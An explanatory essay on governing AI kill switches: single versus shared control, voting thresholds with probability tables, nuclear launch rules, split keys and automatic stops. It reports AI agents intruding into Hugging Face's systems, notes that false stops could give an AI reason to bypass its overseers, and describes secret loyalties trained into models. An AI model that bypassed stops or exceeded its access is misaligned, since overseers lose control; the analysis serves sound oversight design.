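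**Coercion** can work on honest controllers too. In February Anthropic controlled the limits on Claude's military use, and Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. His alternative threat was to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic could afford to refuse and go to court. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might have given in.

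Someone who can cut off access may also **use that power against rivals**. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the programming company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was going to buy it. Companies do not usually have to supply their competitors, and Windsurf could use other models. But if one developer had the only model able to stop a new kind of cyberattack, the same decision could leave a rival defenceless. Governments can use such power against critics, as the California court found the Trump administration had done.

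Finally, a single controller is an obvious **target for attackers**. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued certificates that web browsers used to check whether sites were genuine. In 2011 a hacker broke in and issued hundreds of false ones. Someone used a false certificate for Google to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran, without having to break into Google or those people's computers. A body that could authorise or stop every frontier model would attract much more capable attackers than DigiNotar did.

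These failures can also cause one another. A controller under threat makes more mistakes, and one who has grown close to a company may not report its threats. A second safeguard that depends on the same person therefore helps very little.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A controller can also have full legal authority and find that nobody will carry out its decision. In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November, four of the board's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public few details.

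The directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but almost no other power. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four kept a seat on the board.

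The board was not trying to stop an AI system, and a law firm's later review concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. Staff might behave differently if they saw a real danger. But a board that ordered a shutdown would depend on many of the same people to carry it out, who could again overcome its formal power by resigning, appealing to an investor or demanding new directors.

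Whether that outcome was good depends on who was right about Altman. Either way, the employees could defeat the small group that had formal control because the group needed them.

### When control no longer needs cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on people who seize or abuse power. Such people have always needed others to fight, run offices, watch opponents and keep secrets, and those others can refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

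They argue that advanced AI could do much of the work that now requires soldiers, officials and experts, and that, unlike those people, AI systems could be completely obedient to whoever controls them. A head of state, general or chief executive who controlled enough of these systems could therefore seize power with very few human supporters.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

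0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent.

Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If AI does the work of 490 of them, the chance that none of the remaining ten exposes it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. The exact figures mean little, because real people do not decide independently and often wait to see which side is winning, but the number of people who must cooperate clearly matters.

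Davidson and colleagues identify three ways the danger could arise. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that others then install in government or the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade or hack better than anyone else.

Control that could stop a rogue AI could also help its holder become very hard to remove. A gatekeeper who decides who may use a frontier model can keep it from opponents, and a person with a kill switch can turn off the systems those opponents rely on.

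Giving one person or body control also complicates the case for corrigible AI. A system that lets people switch it off is safer than one that resists, but a system that obeys every order will carry out illegal ones too. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which a system could do while still accepting shutdown. Anthropic's two limits on military use, covering autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, have a similar purpose, since in both areas AI could replace people who might refuse orders. The Pentagon's objection applies here too, because if the company alone decides what its AI refuses, the company holds that power instead.

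The argument depends on AI abilities that are still uncertain, especially in the physical world. A coup may also need buildings, vehicles and public acceptance, and robots cannot yet replace an army. Exclusive access also requires a large lead over competitors. Anthropic's tests in June suggested that no such lead existed for the tasks in the Amazon report, because rival models could do them too. The danger would grow if one developer gained a large lead, or if a government took control of several developers.

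### The case for a single controller

Dividing control is the obvious response to these problems, but it creates others. Alexander Hamilton described the main ones in *Federalist No. 70* in 1788, when he argued for a single president instead of an executive council. He wrote that one person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group, and that a group "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

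Delay could be disastrous with AI. OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Lutnick acted in about four hours, but if he had needed three other departments to agree, the order might have taken days. A delay in June would probably have improved the decision, but in a real emergency it could let an attack succeed.

When one person holds a control, everyone at least knows whose job it is to use it, while shared responsibility can also mean that nobody acts. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of a US radar plane had been tracking the helicopters and was supposed to prevent such an attack. Several controllers shared the work, and none of them warned the pilots. The military tried only one officer, and the court acquitted him.

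These are good reasons to let one person shut a system down quickly, but much weaker reasons to let that person alone decide how long it stays off, because others have time to examine the evidence after the shutdown. The need for speed could justify Lutnick's order on the afternoon of 12 June, but it cannot explain why he was still the one deciding two weeks later who could use Mythos 5.

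## Is it safer to require several people to agree?

Lutnick alone decided when to stop Anthropic's models and when to let them return. If three officials had shared those decisions, the outcome would have depended on how many of them had to agree. Requiring everyone to agree to a stop makes mistaken stops rare, but it also lets one hesitant person keep a dangerous system running.

### The arithmetic of agreement

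Suppose three people watch an AI system and judge it independently. Each would stop a dangerous system with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.05.

| Who has to decide to stop | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

If any one of them may stop the system, a danger gets through only when all three miss it, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But a harmless system keeps running only if all three leave it alone, and 0.95³ is about 0.857, so false stops rise to 14.3 percent. If two must agree, a danger gets through when nobody notices it or only one person does:

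0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.028.

Two of three is better than one person on both counts. Requiring all three nearly triples the missed stops.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that one decision in a hundred concerns a real danger. Requiring two of three people to agree to a stop then has the lowest expected loss if a missed stop does between about 3 and 500 times as much harm as a false one. Above 500, it is better to let any one person stop the system, and below 3, to require all three to agree. The ratio could easily be above 500 for a research test and well below that for a system that hospitals depend on.

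Agreement also takes time. If each of three people has an 80 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, at least one will answer in that time 99 percent of the time, at least two 90 percent, and all three only 51 percent.

### One fault that blinds everyone

Independence is the weakest assumption in these figures. Suppose all three people rely on the same monitoring feed, and 5 percent of the time a fault in it hides the danger from all of them. Even if any one of them may stop the system, they now miss

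0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 percent

of dangers, about fifty times as many as before. This is a common-cause failure, like the stolen signing key that would unlock every chip. More people would hardly help, but a second feed would. In the next table any one person may stop the system, and each feed fails 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Who is watching | Missed stops |
|---|---|
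| Three people with one feed | 5.1% |
| Ten people with one feed | 5.0% |
| Two people with a feed each | 2.1% |
| Three people with a feed each | 0.3% |

Two people with separate information miss fewer than half as many dangers as ten who share it.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about technical safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. For example, a developer unwilling to accept a less capable product may neglect several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai would often prioritize research on a method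 that fails under different conditions from the others over research on a more reliable one that fails when they do.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the US system for detecting missile attacks follows this principle by comparing two sources that work in physically different ways, such as infrared satellites and ground radar. In 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a false alarm from the satellites Petrov was monitoring, but it could not have produced a radar echo. However, US radars may need about ten minutes from launch to detect an intercontinental missile, and the president may decide before then.

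People can share a fault even when their instruments don't. Three reviewers tend to make the same mistakes if they trained together, defer to the same senior colleague, or read the same AI-written summary of an agent's logs.

Having colleagues can also make each person less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security for three reasons: a shared fault could disable them all, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected. In the example, three people are worse than one if working together makes each of them catch fewer than about 54 percent of dangers, since the chance that all three miss a danger is then more than 0.46³, or roughly 0.1. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But Bunn replied in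 *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that the argument only shows a need to think carefully about numbers, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

People can usually reverse a mistaken stop, but they can't recall published weights or undo an attack. This suggests letting any one person stop a system but requiring several to agree to start, release or restart it.

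For a release, the two halves of this advice are the same rule, since any one of the three people can block it if all three must approve. A restart is different because the group has already had one chance to catch the danger. Suppose any one of the three may stop the system, and they then re-examine it from scratch with the same error rates as before.

| Who can restart the system | Dangerous system ends up running | Harmless system stays off |
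|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.2% | Almost never |
| One named person | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Two of three | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Letting any one of three people stop a system loses nearly all its benefit if any one of them can also restart it. A dangerous system then ends up running 27 percent of the time, even though the group fails to stop it at first in only 0.1 percent of cases. Requiring two people to agree to a restart is probably adequate for an ordinary product, and requiring all three makes sense where a mistake could be catastrophic.

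These percentages make every restart rule look somewhat better than it is, because people who have just argued about a system do not really consider it afresh. Restarting can also be urgent, as it was for the security staff who lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model where the people an AI agent affects have a say over it. The model sets separate margins of support for starting the agent and for letting it continue.

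### When the most alarmed person decides

The main objection to letting anyone press the switch is the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose that several people can each take an action alone, and that all of them want only the common good. Their judgements will differ, and the action will happen if even one of them thinks it worthwhile. The group will therefore act more often than it should, even if nobody is unusually foolish. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less.

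For releases, the curse is an argument for requiring agreement. If ten people could each publish a model's weights, the most optimistic of them would decide for everyone. But the curse also applies to stops, where the most alarmed person decides. In the example, false stops rise from 5 percent with one person to 14.3 percent with three, 40 percent with ten and 92 percent with fifty. Missed stops are already down to 0.1 percent with three people, so giving the switch to more people mostly adds false stops. It also makes it more likely that one of them is malicious or is taking money from a competitor.

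Frequent false stops waste time, make operators distrust the switch, and lead managers to look for ways around it. In the Off-Switch Game, false stops also give a system a reason to bypass its human.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. But a controller who follows it will wait until a colleague is also alarmed before stopping the system. If all three controllers do this, the any-one rule becomes a two-of-three rule, and missed stops rise from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects for a different reason, arguing from history that people who acted without permission have often done good.

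The asymmetry still holds, but the curse limits how far to rely on it. Letting any one person stop a system works best when only a few people have that power, they have separate information, and someone reviews each stop quickly. Where even a brief interruption would be dangerous, as in a hospital, two people should probably have to agree to a stop, unless staff can switch to a backup.

### Two keys and one president

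Nuclear weapons are the longest-running test of these ideas. The two-person rule prevents anyone from handling or launching them alone. In an underground launch centre for US Minuteman missiles, two officers had to turn their keys together. The switches were twelve feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. Turning both keys cast only one "launch vote". Wiese's US Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, confirms that two separate crews must still vote before a missile will launch.

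Requiring two votes to launch protects well against a rogue officer, but it gives officers very little power to refuse an order. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of fifty missiles, and Knight-Boyle points out that because two crews' votes are enough, a launch could go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. If each officer independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing, the missiles would launch 99.4 percent of the time. If all five crews had to vote for a launch, that would fall to 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The Air Force chose the threshold to make sure that a valid order is carried out. Crews also have almost no information about why an order was given, so a mistaken order with the right codes would mislead all of them.

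The president alone can order a US nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) says that the president may ask senior officers for advice, but that they must then transmit and carry out the order. The National Security Council first wrote this policy down in 1948. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* says President Truman originally wanted the policy to limit what his generals could do. It later became a way to act fast. The former CIA director Michael Hayden said of the system, "It's not designed to debate the decision." Experts estimate that a president who learned of an incoming attack would have less than ten minutes to decide.

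Because control over nuclear weapons rested with one person who might die, earlier presidents delegated some of it in advance. Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Under those orders, the lack of a presidential decision would have led to a launch, whereas a fail-safe system would not launch without one. President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders, and the government later withdrew all of the commanders' advance authority.

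Sole authority reverses the asymmetry, since one person can start something that nobody can undo. The need for speed may justify that when missiles are already on their way. It is a much weaker reason when the president wants to strike first and nobody is attacking, because there is then time to consult. Reformers therefore concentrate on first strikes:

- Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who also wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, would require approval from Congress.
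- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the defence secretary to certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack.

Knight-Boyle sees problems with both. Officials could disagree about whether an attack had begun, and the delay might weaken deterrence. Two unelected officials would also gain an effective veto over an elected president. Informal arrangements are worse. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a launch, but they had no duty to obey Schlesinger over the president. The debate returned in May 2026, during the war with Iran, when Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned about the president's psychology in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*.

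The argument from speed also applies to stopping an AI system, but it hardly applies to releasing one. A company that waits a week for a second signature before releasing a model may lose sales, but it can still release it afterwards.

### What happened on submarine B-59

Popular accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis often credit one man's vote with saving the world. On 27 October 1962, American ships were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, but the rules required three officers to agree, and Vasili Arkhipov alone refused.

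The witnesses support only parts of this. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, recalled that Savitsky lost his temper under water and ordered the torpedo made ready. In the National Security Archive's translation of his account, Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said the danger came later. As the National Security Archive (2022) summarises his account, B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and gunfire. Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He calmed the captain down, and the order never reached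 the torpedo officer.

Arkhipov saw the exchange on the tower, but Ketov was not on board, and neither Orlov nor two other officers whose recollections survive saw it. In his only known public talk about the incident, in 1997, Arkhipov described Savitsky as blinded and shocked but left out his own part. Peace News, after comparing the accounts, concludes that Arkhipov probably did help to change Savitsky's mind, and treats it as established that Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers. In Ketov's version, nobody voted. A blocked stairway delayed Savitsky, and a colleague then persuaded him to change his mind.

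The case is therefore weak evidence for a voting rule and better evidence for having a second senior person present, particularly one who can see something the first cannot. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov's advantage was that he could still see the American signals from the tower.

### Keys that several people must combine

An organisation can enforce a requirement for agreement by splitting a cryptographic key, so that a set number of holders must combine their parts to use it. One method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The organisation picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

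y = 7 + 3x.

It gives Ana the point (1, 10), Ben (2, 13) and Chloe (3, 16), and destroys the original. Any two of them can work out the line and find the secret, which is the line's value where x is 0. Ana and Ben, for example, find that the slope is 3, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. Ana alone can't work out the secret, because a line through her point could have any value where x is 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing. To require three holders, they use a curve that three points determine.

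Requiring more shares makes theft harder but increases the risk that lost shares will lock the organisation out. If each of three holders has a 5 percent chance of losing a share, the organisation is locked out 14.3 percent of the time when all three shares are required and 0.7 percent of the time when two are. If each share has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, a thief gets enough of them 0.01 percent of the time when all three are required and 0.7 percent of the time when two are.

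In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study such methods, had to annul an online election because one trustee lost his share of the key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association had split the key among three trustees, all of whom had to take part in the count. According to Turner, the association afterwards adopted a two-of-three threshold.

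Even a sensible threshold can cause delays. The master key for the internet's domain name system is kept in guarded hardware, and using it takes at least three smart cards out of a maximum of seven. In February 2020 the lock on a safe failed the day before a signing ceremony, and IANA postponed the ceremony (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the key holders, describes finding three key holders who could stay on for several days while technicians got into the safe. The delay did no harm because the schedule had slack. An emergency stop would have no slack, so split keys are suitable for starting an AI system but not for stopping one.

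For AI, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, with several parties jointly authorising the weights' release. The number of approvals required could also depend on the stakes. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), which is about safekeeping digital assets, lets this number rise with the value of a transaction. Similarly, giving a new tester access to a model might require one approval, while publishing its weights might require five.

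Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the idea to governments that distrust each other. AI chips would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, had signed those rules. If the rules also expired, and every party had to sign the renewal, one government could eventually block everyone's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring a supermajority instead, and a baseline set of rules that would apply when the parties disagree.

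Splitting a key among several people divides responsibility as well as power. Each person may sign because the others have, and assume that someone else has read the file.

### Automatic stops that need a signature to end

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a design that combines an automatic stop with a human restart. Software halts an agent when its behaviour has drifted so far from what its operators approved, and for so long, that the system's own recovery procedure cannot fix it. The software may not then change its own limits. It assembles a record of what happened, and a named person adds a decision and the reasons for it. That person's digital signature covers both the record and the decision, so the system cannot forge a human decision and the person cannot alter the evidence without detection.

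For more serious cases, an operator can require signatures from several people. In simulated attacks on a system requiring two signatures, all 2,000 attempts to restart the agent with a single stolen key failed. This shows that the software counts signatures correctly, but not that the signatories decide well. Fernandez acknowledges that someone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, although the record then proves who signed it.

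The stop happens without waiting for anyone, but the agent stays off until enough signatories respond, which could take all night if the halt comes in the evening. Named signatures reduce the problem of shared responsibility, because no signatory can later deny having approved a restart. But every signatory reads the same record, produced by the halted system's own software, so if that record is wrong, requiring five signatures is not much safer than requiring one.

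### Separate bodies with separate information

That weakness disappears only if some of the people deciding have another source of information. In July 2026 Hugging Face saw the intrusion in its own systems and stopped it, while OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Oversight of a frontier model could be deliberately divided to provide similarly different views. The developer would watch the model's reasoning, the cloud company would watch its network traffic and use of computing power, and an outside evaluator would run its own tests. Any of them could pause the model, and at least two would have to agree to restart it. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match rests on a similar idea, though both may be looking at the same image.

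Aarne and Petrie describe a hardware version for two rival blocs of countries. Each bloc designs and makes its own security processor, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor without the other noticing. They suggest this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. The blocs would still need to trust one shared part, the enclosure protecting the mechanism that compares the outputs.

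Separate bodies don't delay stopping a system if each can act alone, but they can delay a restart for days while they argue over evidence that only one of them has. They also need access to a company's secrets, which gives spies more places to steal them from. And each body may assume that another is dealing with an alarm. One way to prevent this is to decide which body must respond first to each kind of alarm, while leaving the others free to stop the system.

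### A quick review after every stop

The harm from a false stop depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a harmless system comes up for a stop decision ten times a year. If any one of three people can stop it, they will wrongly stop it about 1.4 times a year. If each stop lasts 18 days, as the June controls on Anthropic did, the system is off for about 26 days a year. If a panel reviews each stop within two days, it is off for about three. A fast review therefore greatly reduces the harm from letting one worried person stop the system, without delaying the stop.

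OpenAI's 30-minute procedure puts a short check before the pause instead, which prevents some false stops but lets a real attack run longer. The procedure would be too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's.

Somebody also has to decide what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the stop lapses, a company can get its system back by stalling, but if it continues, an official can keep a rival's or critic's system shut down indefinitely by preventing the panel from meeting. For a system that might be catastrophically dangerous, the stop should probably continue, but only if a second official who had no part in the original order signs a short extension and publishes the reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such requirement.
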